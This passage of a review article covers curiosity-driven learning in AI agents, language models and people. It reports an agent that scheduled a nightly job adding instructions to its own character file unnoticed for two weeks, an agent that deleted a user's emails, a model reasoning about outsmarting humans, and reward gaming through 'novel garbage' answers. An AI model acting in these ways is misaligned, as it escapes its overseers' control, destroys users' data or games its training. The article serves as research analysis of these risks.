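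Zhao and colleagues intend this reward to measure how much the model would improve by training on the problem, but it measures only how hard the problem is for the model now. If a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess between two possible outputs, the proposer earns about 0.5 each time and the solver learns nothing.

The trained models were tested on standard coding and mathematics problems written by people. The table gives the average of the coding and mathematics scores.

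| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, which was trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. Several models trained on mathematics problems still did better in mathematics alone. The "zero" in the name refers only to curated problems, since the starting models had already learned from a great deal of human writing and code.

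In a test with a general 7-billion-parameter model, the curiosity reward for proposing good problems accounted for only a small part of the gain. The full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8, and the score still reached 45.4 when the proposer wrote problems on request without any training. Variety mattered more than the reward, because the score reached only 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw earlier problems as examples to differ from.

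The Llama model also produced some worrying reasoning, in one case writing that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems need oversight even if people no longer write the tasks. A few such sentences are weak evidence about how a model would behave, and it is unclear where this one came from. Still, the reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't discourage such reasoning when the answer is correct.

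### Asking a language model what is interesting

A task can have the right difficulty and still be pointless. A robot that can stack red blocks could learn to stack blue ones, then green ones, and make measurable progress each time. *OMNI* (2023) addresses this by using a language model to select the learnable tasks that are also interesting. Its premise is that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing captures a sense of what people find worthwhile, which nobody has managed to write down as a formula.

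*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) has a language model write new tasks and the code for their environments. The archive of earlier tasks is too long for the model to read at once, so the system shows it a small batch of related tasks before it writes a new one. The system then retrieves the archived tasks most similar to the new one, and a model judges whether the new task is interesting by comparison, for example because it is surprising or adds variety. This check helps because models are often better at judging ideas than producing them.

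Interestingness in Schmidhuber's sense depends only on the agent's own compressor, whereas a language model's judgement of what is interesting reflects human taste. Tasks chosen by a language model are therefore more likely to be useful to people. However, the model may reject tasks that look dull to people but would teach the agent a lot.

### Goals chosen for expected surprise

Recent work also asks how an agent could form its own objectives without a separate judge. Gershman proposes that an agent should choose the goals that it expects to go better than it currently predicts. For any goal, let V be the discounted reward that the agent would actually collect by pursuing it, and V̂ the agent's present estimate of that reward. At each step, the agent's reward prediction error is

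δ(t) = R(t) + γV̂(t+1) − V̂(t),

where R(t) is 1 when the agent has reached the goal and 0 otherwise. When these errors are added up with discounting, each estimate V̂ cancels against the next except the very first, which leaves

expected prediction error = V − V̂.

Suppose an agent scores each goal by taking the value it could achieve and subtracting its own estimate of that value. If it could reach a hilltop with a value of 0.8 but estimates only 0.3, the goal scores 0.5. Once the agent knows the way, its estimate rises to 0.8 and the score falls to zero, so it picks another goal. A hill that it cannot climb, and does not expect to climb, also scores zero. If it wrongly expects 0.6 from that hill, the score is −0.6 and the agent avoids it. An agent rewarded for the size of the error, regardless of sign, would be drawn to that hill.

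An agent that defines its own rewards could declare everything rewarding. Gershman argues that it would gain nothing by doing so, because its expectations would rise along with its rewards until the difference between them shrank to zero. The harder problem is that the agent does not know a goal's value, V, in advance. If it did, it would correct its estimate and the error would disappear. It must therefore learn to predict which kinds of goals tend to exceed its expectations. Gershman reports no experiments with such an agent and acknowledges that the idea is not yet a practical algorithm.

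### Thirty hours without a task

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) removed the reward. They connected a coding assistant based on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to a simulated body on a small island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen such agents, all named Eko, spent thirty hours there, each alone. A program prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped, but gave it no task. The island reset every hour, and the agent kept only the text files in which it had recorded events and techniques. The language model's weights never changed.

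The agents climbed hills, built towers, laid out letters and constellations, and went bowling with the rock. Some tested hypotheses. One compared throws from the ground with throws in mid-jump and found that a block thrown in mid-jump gains the speed of the jump. Six agents discovered this trick, which the designers did not know their simulator allowed.

Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything useful by giving them four tasks and comparing them with thirteen agents that had never seen the island. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers in an hour, compared with two of the new agents. The experienced agents also placed an average of 10.3 objects on the highest peak, while the new agents placed 3.5. The two groups did about equally well at building the tallest tower.

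The agents' skills were stored in their text files. The island starts with enough cubes for two towers, and throwing the rock hard produces more cubes. When the experimenters deleted every mention of this technique from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks did not change. The files also preserved mistakes. One agent had recorded that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers after the experimenters deleted this false note.

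The agents' instructions described them as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, so the main runs cannot show whether the agents' curiosity arose on its own or came from following the prompt. For this reason, Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents with a shorter prompt that omitted the description. The comparison group had no experience of the island, so the results show that free exploration is better than none, but not that it teaches more than thirty hours of assigned practice would.

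### Creative freedom against control

An agent that can invent any task may invent one that its designers would have forbidden. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that this difficulty is fundamental to open-ended search, which keeps producing new things without a fixed target. They distinguish what the designers want (the ideal objective), what the algorithm selects for (the explicit incentives) and what the resulting agents pursue (the agent incentives).

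In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is close to the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is often only a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something valuable. Biological evolution illustrates this if we imagine that its purpose was to produce beneficial intelligence. It selected only for survival and reproduction, and among many other things it produced people, who want food and sex but use birth control to avoid reproducing. At each step, the connection to the supposed purpose weakens, and a designer has less influence over the outcome.

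Ecoffet and colleagues do not think closer control is always better. They argue that most of what people value, such as justice and intellectual work, depends on people having moved beyond the imperative to reproduce, and that designers might want an artificial agent to outgrow a crude incentive too. This argument relies on a favourable example, because the people judging the result share the values that evolution produced. An agent that outgrew its incentives could as easily adopt aims that people find worthless or dangerous. The paper itself cites the thesis that a highly capable system can pursue almost any goal.

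Ecoffet and colleagues also compare two societies that are trying to develop a technology. One lets scientists study anything and publish everything, so it makes rapid progress but may also spread the means to build weapons. The other has a central agency that decides what scientists work on and what they may share, and it probably makes little progress. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know the best arrangement between these extremes.

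*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) is somewhat more hopeful. It accepts that the danger grows when a system can act on its inventions immediately. It treats open-ended search as a very aggressive form of exploration and suggests adapting existing safeguards from reinforcement learning, such as penalties for large side effects. But these safeguards require a description of the effects to avoid, and Sheth and colleagues argue that nobody can list the possible failures of a system meant to produce things its designers did not foresee.

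They define a system as open-ended if its products keep becoming harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, but easier to predict for one who keeps watching. A safety test reflects what the testers know at the time, so such a system may pass today and later produce something far more dangerous. But a program that composes endlessly surprising melodies would also satisfy the definition, and it is unlikely to hurt anyone. The argument is strongest for systems that can act on the world or design things that people could use as weapons.

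Sheth and colleagues also cite recent incidents with AI agents. One deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask for confirmation. This was more a failure of memory than of invention, since the agent was still pursuing its assigned task. In a case closer to their concern, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing its own character, and its user noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later.

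Designers can limit the tasks an agent may invent, though this also limits what it can discover. Absolute Zero rejects programs that use certain sensitive software packages or give different outputs on different runs. Requiring consistent outputs keeps checking simple but excludes every problem that involves chance, which Zhao and colleagues hope to include later. PowerPlay's users can insert their own tasks at regular intervals, which changes the solver and therefore which tasks are easiest to invent next. Schmidhuber did not consider this sufficient for a fully general version. He advised against running one on networked computers where it could control physical devices or acquire more resources, because its self-made tasks might conflict with what people want.

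Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents play freely only in isolated simulations that record everything, and requiring them to follow instructions elsewhere. But an agent that leaves the simulation keeps what it learned there. With Eko, a person can read the text files and delete an unwanted technique before giving the agent a job, although the files keep growing and the agents rarely remove anything. Absolute Zero stores what it learns in the model's weights, where no one can simply find a skill and delete it.

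## What the theory says of art, science and human curiosity

Schmidhuber argues that physicists, composers, painters and comedians all seek the same reward he gives his artificial agents, which comes from finding a shorter description of what they have observed. If he is right, human curiosity should follow learning progress, a prediction psychologists can test.

### Science, music, drawing and jokes

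Each new law lets physicists compress their data about the world further. Newton's law of gravity made some wrong predictions, so a compressor using it would have to store corrections. Einstein's general relativity explained many of these deviations, which made those corrections unnecessary. On this view, physicists choose an experiment because it may produce data with an undiscovered regularity.

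Schmidhuber considers which song a listener should play next. She can learn nothing more from a song she has just heard ten times, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality sounds arbitrary. She should pick a song with some unexpected harmonies whose pattern she can learn quickly. He explains the limited popularity of Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music in the same way. The frequency ratios between its successive notes are often not simple fractions, so most listeners can't find the structure. People who have studied the method tend to like it more.

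Schmidhuber's examples from visual art are two of his own drawings, which he completed after hundreds of failed attempts. One shows a woman's face whose features follow a simple geometric grid. The other shows a butterfly and a vase with a flower, built from a repeating pattern of circles. Most viewers notice that the curves fit together, but few can say how. He says people who understand the construction tend to appreciate the butterfly drawing more. A viewer gets the reward while discovering the regularity.

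In Schmidhuber's account, a comedian combines familiar ideas that share a regularity the audience had not noticed, so the combination takes fewer bits to describe than the ideas do separately. He quotes no joke, but a pun fits this description because one string of sounds has two meanings. He compares laughter with the pleasure of learning a skill. When he taught himself to juggle three balls in front of a mirror, he saw an "idiotic grin" on his face whenever he improved, and he later saw the same grin on his daughter when she first stood up.

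Schmidhuber argues that the main difference between science and art is that a scientist can write down a newly discovered regularity. Someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without knowing which memories have become easier to compress.

Schmidhuber denies that art has an ideal ratio of order to surprise, which earlier attempts to apply information theory to art had looked for. A nursery rhyme contains the same mixture of repetition and variation for everyone, but a child may still be learning its pattern long after the parents have tired of it. A fixed ratio would give the rhyme the same score for the child and the parents, whereas learning progress depends on what each listener already knows and how fast they learn.

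### Predictions and explanations after the fact

Most of these explanations come after the fact. Under the theory, a song bores people who have already learned its pattern or cannot learn it, and pleases people who are still learning it. Since nobody has measured a listener's compressor, the theory can explain any reaction to any song. If twelve-tone music had become popular, Schmidhuber could have said that its strict rules gave listeners plenty to discover. The account of jokes is also too broad, because a good analogy in a physics lecture connects two familiar ideas in the same way but rarely makes anyone laugh.

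The theory does not explain some pleasures well. Many people play a favourite song hundreds of times, long after they could hum every note. Schmidhuber counts pleasure that comes from associations, such as a song's link to a first kiss, as external reward and sets it aside. This may be correct, but it also lets him discount cases that don't fit the theory.

The theory becomes testable once someone measures learning separately from enjoyment. Schmidhuber proposed showing people sequences of events with hidden patterns, asking them to predict what comes next, and having them rate the reward they feel. He also suggested recording their brain activity during the task. The theory predicts that the reward will be strongest when people's predictions improve fastest, and will vanish when the predictions become perfect or stop improving. If people instead enjoyed being right, the reward would peak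 at the end of learning, and if they enjoyed surprise, it would be highest at the beginning and never fade for random events.

### Adults choosing what to learn

Psychologists have mostly tested a related prediction, that people choose activities in which they are improving. An early experiment, by Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb in 2014, did not support it. Adults chose among 64 games and rated how much progress they were making, but their ratings did not predict which games they chose next. People may judge their own progress badly, however. The players moved from easier to harder games and preferred new ones.

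*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) measured progress from performance instead. The data came from 382 adults who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each of 250 turns, a player chose a family, guessed which of two foods one of its members liked, and learned the answer. The food preferences of three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and those of the fourth were random. About half the players were told to learn as much as possible about all four families for a later test, while the rest could play as they liked. The table shows how each group divided its choices.

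| What determined a monster's food | Told to learn (% of choices) | Free to play (% of choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Its only varying feature | 20.6 | 33.0 |
| One of two varying features | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| Two features in combination | 23.2 | 22.2 |
| Chance | 36.9 | 23.4 |

The players told to learn spent the most time on the family that nobody could learn, much like an agent with a noisy television. But they had a reason to keep trying, since they expected a test on every family. In the other group, 52 of 186 players mastered all three learnable families without being asked to.

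Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices using the proportion of correct guesses in the last 15 attempts at each family and the change in that proportion between the earlier and later attempts, which was their measure of learning progress. For more than 70 per cent of players, a model with both quantities fitted better than a model with either one alone. Among players who sought difficulty, those guided mainly by progress were less drawn to the random family than those guided mainly by low scores. They were also more likely to master all three rules (64 per cent compared with 35 per cent).

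This shows that progress affects people's choices, but not that most people seek it. The average weight on progress was only 0.08 in the free group and 0.06 in the other, with standard deviations of about 0.64. Many players must have had negative weights, meaning that progress in a family made them less likely to choose that family.

*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 55 adults played hide-and-seek. Three characters hid behind a hedge, and the player guessed where the chosen one would reappear. One character's position was very noisy, another often moved to a new area, and the third was intermediate in both respects. Players could switch characters at any time and earned nothing for correct guesses.

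Players tended to stay with a character while their guesses were improving. A one-standard-deviation increase in progress lowered the rate of switching by about 12 per cent. When players did switch, novelty affected their choice more than expected progress did. One extra standardised unit of novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.39, compared with 1.27 for expected progress, although the effect of novelty weakened over time. Players liked the noisy character least, and it was the only one for which their guesses did not improve.

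These results agree with Schmidhuber's prediction, but learning progress has modest effects, and the experiments measure choices, not pleasure. Poli and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether learning progress activates the brain's reward circuits.

The experiments also measure something different from compression progress. Schmidhuber tests the old and new compressors on the same history, while these studies compare a person's errors on different trials. A lucky guess after a bad one therefore counts as progress. If a character moves to a new hiding place, the player's error jumps and progress becomes negative, just when there is something new to learn. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose ignoring the sign, so that a sudden rise in error would also attract a learner. They call for new experiments to distinguish the definitions.

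*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that the effort people expect does not affect their curiosity. This is another problem for the theory, because if curiosity depended on how fast people expected to learn, they should be less curious about the same knowledge when it takes longer to acquire. Curiosity may instead depend on how much people expect to learn in total.

### Infants and young children

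Researchers can measure how long infants look at something, even though infants cannot rate their enjoyment. De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, describe an experiment in which eight-month-olds watched a shape disappear and reappear in one of four parts of a screen. In each sequence, one location was more likely than the others. Suppose the shape's first appearance in one location raises an infant's probability for that location from 25 to 40 per cent and lowers each of the others to 20. The surprise is 2 bits, but the information gain is about 0.08 bits. Infants looked longer when information gain was higher, and it predicted looking time better than surprise did.

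De Boer and colleagues tested 60 of these children again at three and a half. The children's IQ was related to how closely their looking had followed information gain in infancy. The researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance but later changed the measure of looking and the statistical model and added a rule for excluding outliers, so the link needs replication.

The evidence from older children is more mixed. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, gave the hide-and-seek game to 102 four-year-olds and analysed the results of 87. When the children switched characters, they preferred ones that were newer or offered more learning progress. The odds ratio was 1.34 for novelty and 1.42 for progress, though the estimate for progress was imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 1.02 to 1.99). The size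 of the expected error made no difference.

As a group, the children did not get significantly better at guessing. Those who did improve stayed longer with a character while they were making progress, as the theory predicts. Those who performed poorly were more likely to leave after progress. But if a child is not learning, much of the measured progress may be chance variation between guesses.

A preference for new things may also have little to do with learning. *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner* (2025) separated how new an option looked from how uncertain children were about it, and found that a new appearance alone made young children explore more. It attributes this to novelty automatically capturing their attention. Exploration also changes with age. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (2025) found that older children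 switched more often between a toy's functions and stopped playing sooner.

### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

The tasks so far offer only a few choices. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared adults and children with artificial agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and try to survive. The people played for up to 20 minutes without being told the aim or shown a score. The agents trained for a million steps, some with intrinsic rewards and some with a reward based on the game's achievements.

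Adults scored higher than the agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure of exploration. The agents with the designed reward did about as well as adults on one measure, the average number of achievements per game. The researchers then calculated three quantities from each player's record:

- Entropy measures how varied the player's situations were.
- Information gain, as they estimated it, measures how new the player's actions were. The total for an action in a given situation is log(1 + N), where N is the number of times the player has tried it, so each repetition adds less.
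- Empowerment measures how much influence a player's actions have over what happens next. If every action leaves the player in the same situation, empowerment is zero. If the player can reliably bring about any of four different results, it is 2 bits.

Players with higher entropy and empowerment consistently unlocked more achievements, but the link with information gain was less consistent. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety is a better guide early in exploration and that control is a better guide later. Children who talked to themselves about their goals tended to explore more successfully.

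The weak result for information gain is evidence against one way of estimating it more than against learning progress. A player can raise that estimate by trying useless actions in one situation after another, even after learning that they never work. Part of the result for the other two quantities may also come from how the researchers defined a situation. Their definition includes what the player is carrying, so making a new tool creates new situations and also counts as an achievement. The correlations therefore do not show that players were seeking variety or control.

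### Goals chosen by people and language models

Systems such as OMNI use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, on the assumption that it has learned what people find interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested a related assumption by comparing 175 people with five language models, each of which ran the task 50 times. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and tried to make it by putting two or four ingredients in the right order. Players then took a surprise test on all six potions, and received nothing extra for learning the recipes.

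People gradually learned different recipes and often practised them in rotation. They succeeded in 40 per cent of the free rounds and 64 per cent of the test questions on these potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people in the free rounds but less often in the test, because they tended to find an easy recipe and repeat it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost perfectly in the test and resembled people in how often it chose easy potions, but its choices were less varied and its runs were more alike.

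Asking models to reason step by step or to imitate the human players made little difference to the overall result. The people played on a screen and the five models played through text, but GPT-5.4 also differed from people when it used the original screen version. Newer models may behave differently, and a model that repeats easy recipes in a game might still recognise an interesting research problem.

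In an earlier analysis of the same human players, Molinaro and colleagues (2024) attributed the players' choices to "latent" learning progress, which does not show in their results. For example, a two-ingredient potion has twelve possible recipes. A player who has tried and ruled out eleven knows the answer before ever succeeding. A measure based on success rates, like the one Ten and colleagues used, would record no progress.

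### Looks's two qualifications

Moshe Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, accepts that compression progress can be rewarding but argues that people also care what the data are about. He was responding to a case in which learning a random-number generator's starting value saves many bits but interests no one. He proposes multiplying progress by a weight for the importance of the data. If news about a friend has a weight of 10 and banknote serial numbers have a weight of 0.1, saving 5 bits on the news is worth 50, while saving 100 bits on the serial numbers is worth 10.

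Looks gives faces and personal relationships as the clearest examples, and argues that even music and mathematics matter to people because they develop from bodily experience. He acknowledges that weights make the theory more realistic but less simple. They also make it harder to test, since a psychologist who chose the weights after seeing what people liked could explain any preference. The designer of an artificial agent would have to supply the weights.

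His second qualification concerns time. Experiments suggest that people and many animals discount a reward by roughly 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay, while many artificial agents discount it by γᵗ. Discounting by 1/(1 + t) can make people change their minds. Suppose a person can have a reward of 6 after ten days or 10 after twelve. The present values are 6/11 ≈ 0.55 and 10/13 ≈ 0.77, so the person plans to wait for the larger reward. Ten days later, the smaller reward is available immediately and worth 6, while the larger is two days away and worth 3.3, so the person takes the smaller. With γᵗ discounting and γ = 0.9 per day, the larger reward is always worth more.

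Looks argues that this makes people bad at pacing their own discoveries. A reader of a detective novel can turn to the last page and lose the pleasure of working out the answer, while a viewer of the same story in a cinema has to wait. He therefore expects people to prefer experiences that limit how fast they use up the reward, even if a perfectly patient person could get more from one without the limit. He reports no experiment on art, but researchers could test the idea by letting only some viewers skip ahead and comparing how much each group enjoyed the story.

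## Curiosity rewards in training language models

A language model trains on a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so unlike a new game-playing agent, it does not start from random actions. But it still has to try an unusual solution before it can learn that the solution works. Since 2025, researchers have adapted many of the curiosity rewards used in games to models that solve mathematics problems, act in simulated households and hold conversations.

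### Why untried solutions go unrewarded

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a reinforcement-learning loop. The model observes the question and the text it has written so far. Its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), which the environment only adds to the text. The reward is usually zero until the answer is complete. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program then checks the result, for example against a known solution.

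A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a model can solve a question only by an unusual method, which it uses in one answer out of 1,000. Then 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 answers contain a success. In every other group, all 16 rewards are equal, so A is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from the question.

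Training can also make rare methods rarer. Methods that are already common appear in more groups and get reinforced more often, and since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, other methods become less likely. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) review the evidence for this in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*. The variety of a model's outputs falls sharply early in training, and some studies found that the original model solves more problems than the trained one when both get many attempts at each. Other studies found that longer training expands the set of problems a model can solve.

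### Uncertainty at each word

One remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over several possible next tokens. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *CDE* that this bonus does not depend on which token the model picks. If the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 and a minus sign 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits whichever sign it writes. A confident mistake therefore gets the same bonus as an unusual choice that turns out to be right.

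Their own token-level bonus uses the critic, a network that estimates the final reward after each token. The critic is a standard part of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), another common training algorithm. Dai and colleagues gave it K outputs, called heads, and could train each on a different random sample of the data. The bonus is the heads' disagreement:

B(t) = standard deviation of V̂₁(t), …, V̂_K(t),

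where V̂ₖ(t) is head k's estimate of the reward, given the question and the text up to that token. This resembles the disagreement between world models, except that the heads disagree about the reward and not about what will happen next. The average disagreement fell during training and was smaller on training questions than on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect of a novelty measure.

Uncertainty about the next word can also guide exploration without a bonus reward. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) finds the points in an answer where the model was most uncertain and starts new attempts from there, much as Go-Explore returns to a promising place before exploring.

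### Surprise at a whole answer

Dai and colleagues also tested a bonus for the whole answer, to use with GRPO:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(token t | question and earlier tokens),

where T is the number of tokens and π is the probability that the model gave each one. This is the average code length per token, so the bonus is high for an answer that the model was unlikely to write.

Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, was trained on mathematics problems and tested on four sets of competition problems. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

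| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 46.5 |
| PPO, disagreement between 2 heads | 46.6 |
| PPO, disagreement between 16 heads | 48.6 |
| GRPO, no bonus | 48.2 |
| GRPO, surprise bonus throughout | 48.2 |
| GRPO, surprise bonus early in training only | 50.6 |

The surprise bonus helped only if its weight fell during training. With the bonus, the model solved 48.5 per cent of the problems from one 2024 competition at least once in 16 attempts, up from 41.9 per cent. The set has 30 problems, so the gain is about two problems and the evidence for a benefit is modest.

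Visit counts are harder to apply to text. Dai and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and counted how many answers fell into each cell of a grid. Most fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts could not distinguish one line of reasoning from another. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists alternatives, including bonuses that depend on the answer's outcome, comparisons of meaning by a separate program, and novelty scores based on the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text.

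Random Network Distillation, which rewards an agent for its error in copying a fixed random network, can also use hidden states. According to *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Gao and colleagues had applied it to reasoning by 2025. In the version by Punjwani and Goldblum, the program averages the hidden states over all tokens of an answer, at three depths in the model. For each depth ℓ this gives a list of numbers h(ℓ), and the novelty of the answer is

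r_novelty = average over ℓ of ‖f*(h(ℓ)) − f(h(ℓ))‖ / √d,

where f* is the fixed network for that depth, f is the network learning to copy it, and d is the number of outputs.

### Novel nonsense

A language model can generate noise itself, even though the environment adds none when the model writes an answer. A string of random symbols is surprising by Dai and colleagues' measure, and its hidden states are likely to be unfamiliar to a network trained on ordinary answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the program adds half the novelty score. An ordinary correct answer with a novelty of 0.2 earns 1.1, while a nonsense string with a novelty of 5 earns 1.5. Punjwani and Goldblum found that training became unstable when they gave the bonus to all answers, because the model could raise its reward by producing "novel garbage".

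They therefore give the bonus only to correct answers:

r = r_correct + λ · r_novelty · [1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0],

plus a penalty for very long answers. The weight λ sets the strength of the novelty bonus, and no value of λ can lift a wrong answer above a correct one. Dai and colleagues instead limit the bonus to a fraction of the task reward:

r = r_task + ω · min(|r_task|/κ, αB).

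Here ω is the weight that decreases during training, κ sets the limit and α scales the surprise. With ω = 1 and κ = 2, a wrong answer worth −1 can rise to −0.5 at most. Within this limit, a confident mistake can still receive a larger penalty than a hesitant one, so the model can learn even from a group with no correct answers. A bonus reserved for correct answers provides no guidance until the model solves the problem.

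Neither rule checks that the reasoning makes sense. Punjwani and Goldblum found that the reasoning of models trained with the novelty bonus tended to support their final answers less well. When they added the bonus directly to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the model's answers became more varied but its mathematics scores fell slightly below those of DAPO alone. On tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following, it scored lower than the original model. The drops were modest, but the reward could not correct them because it measured only mathematics.

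Variety in wording may also have little value, since a model can increase it by rephrasing the same solution.

### A separate model for exploring

Punjwani and Goldblum's solution is to train one copy of the model to explore and another to answer well. The explorer trains for 200 steps with the novelty bonus. A program then discards answers that are wrong, run too long or repeat themselves in loops. It keeps the shortest remaining answer to each problem, up to 500 in total. The second copy, called the student, learns to imitate these answers and then trains for 100 steps on correctness alone.

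The experiments used three models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The student was more accurate on average than a model trained with DAPO for the same 300 steps, and even than one trained for 1,200. It also solved more problems than either when allowed up to 64 attempts at each. Adding more rounds or more parallel explorers helped further, though the gains levelled off after four rounds or three explorers.

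Replacing Random Network Distillation with either of two other novelty measures lowered the average score by at most 1.6 points, and the method still beat DAPO. In a test with the smallest model, removing either the filtering or the final training brought the score slightly below DAPO's on one set of problems.

### Penalising repeated observations

A model that acts in an environment receives observations that it did not write, so a program can look for novelty there instead of in the model's text. In October 2026, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, proposed a penalty for steps that reveal nothing new:

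r_int = −γ if the agent has already seen the new observation in this episode, and 0 otherwise.

In this formula γ is the size of the penalty, not a discount factor. Over an episode, the penalties add up to γ times the number of repeated observations. The agent earns no bonus for finding something new, so it has no reason to keep seeking new observations once it could finish the task.

They tested the penalty in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in a coffee machine. An impossible action always produces the message "Nothing happens." The first such message in an episode is new, so it isn't penalized, but every later one is, whichever action failed. In one game, an agent trained without the penalty received this message in 31 of its 50 steps and never cooled the mug. An agent trained with the penalty finished the same task in eight steps.

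Dupty and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO for 100 steps, both with and without the penalty, and tested each version on 128 episodes in familiar scenes and 128 in new ones.

| Measure | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success in familiar scenes | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Success in new scenes | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Repeated observations in new scenes | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Episodes in new scenes where the agent found the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |

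These gains are large, but each version was trained only once, so it is unclear how much results vary between runs. The size of the penalty also matters. Dupty and colleagues set it to 1/40 of the reward for success, so forty repeated observations cancel one success. A penalty of 1/100 made no difference, and 1/10 made training unstable.

The evidence from WebShop, a simulated online shop, is harder to interpret. After longer training, the penalised agent succeeded 78.3 per cent of the time, compared with a published figure of 65.0 per cent for GiGPO, a rival training algorithm. But 41 per cent of its steps were repetitive, compared with 43 per cent when Dupty and colleagues ran GiGPO themselves, so less repetition is unlikely to explain much of the difference in success.

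Comparing observations as exact strings works in ALFWorld because the same situation always produces the same text. On a web page with a changing advertisement, every visit would look new, so the agent could avoid the penalty by reloading the page. It would earn no reward for reloading, though, unlike a curiosity-driven agent watching a noisy television.

### RetroAgent's reward for progress

Something new is not always useful for the task. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, reward partial progress instead. After each attempt, the model reviews what it did and estimates the fraction of the task it completed, φ. The program compares this with Φ, the highest success rate that any earlier group of attempts achieved on the same task:

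r_int = max(φ − Φ, 0).

Suppose two out of eight attempts at a shopping task succeeded in the best group so far, so Φ is 0.25. An attempt that finds the right product but fails to buy it might get a φ of 0.6, for a reward of 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. Once some group succeeds in six out of eight attempts, Φ rises to 0.75 and the same partial progress gets no reward.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a reward for improving capability, but φ and Φ measure different things. Φ rises only when attempts succeed completely, so it stays at zero on a task the agent never solves. The agent can then repeatedly earn 0.6 for finding the product without getting any closer to buying it. The reward also depends on the model's own estimate of its progress. In one version, Zhang and colleagues train the model to judge whether an attempt succeeded, but this does not check its estimates of partial progress.

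With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, RetroAgent reports gains over GRPO of 18.3 per cent in ALFWorld, 15.4 per cent in WebShop, 27.1 per cent in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 8.9 per cent in MineSweeper. The method also stores written lessons from earlier attempts and retrieves them for similar tasks, so these gains cannot all be credited to the progress reward.

### Curiosity about a user

In a conversation, the most useful unknown may be the person on the other side. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a simulated teacher to find out how its student likes to learn. A language model played the student, who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After each turn, a second model estimated the probability p of the student's true preference from the conversation so far. The teacher's reward for the turn was

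r_int = p(after the turn) − p(before the turn),

added to an external reward for good teaching. The program needs to know the true preference to calculate this, which is easy with simulated students but would require labelled data from real ones.

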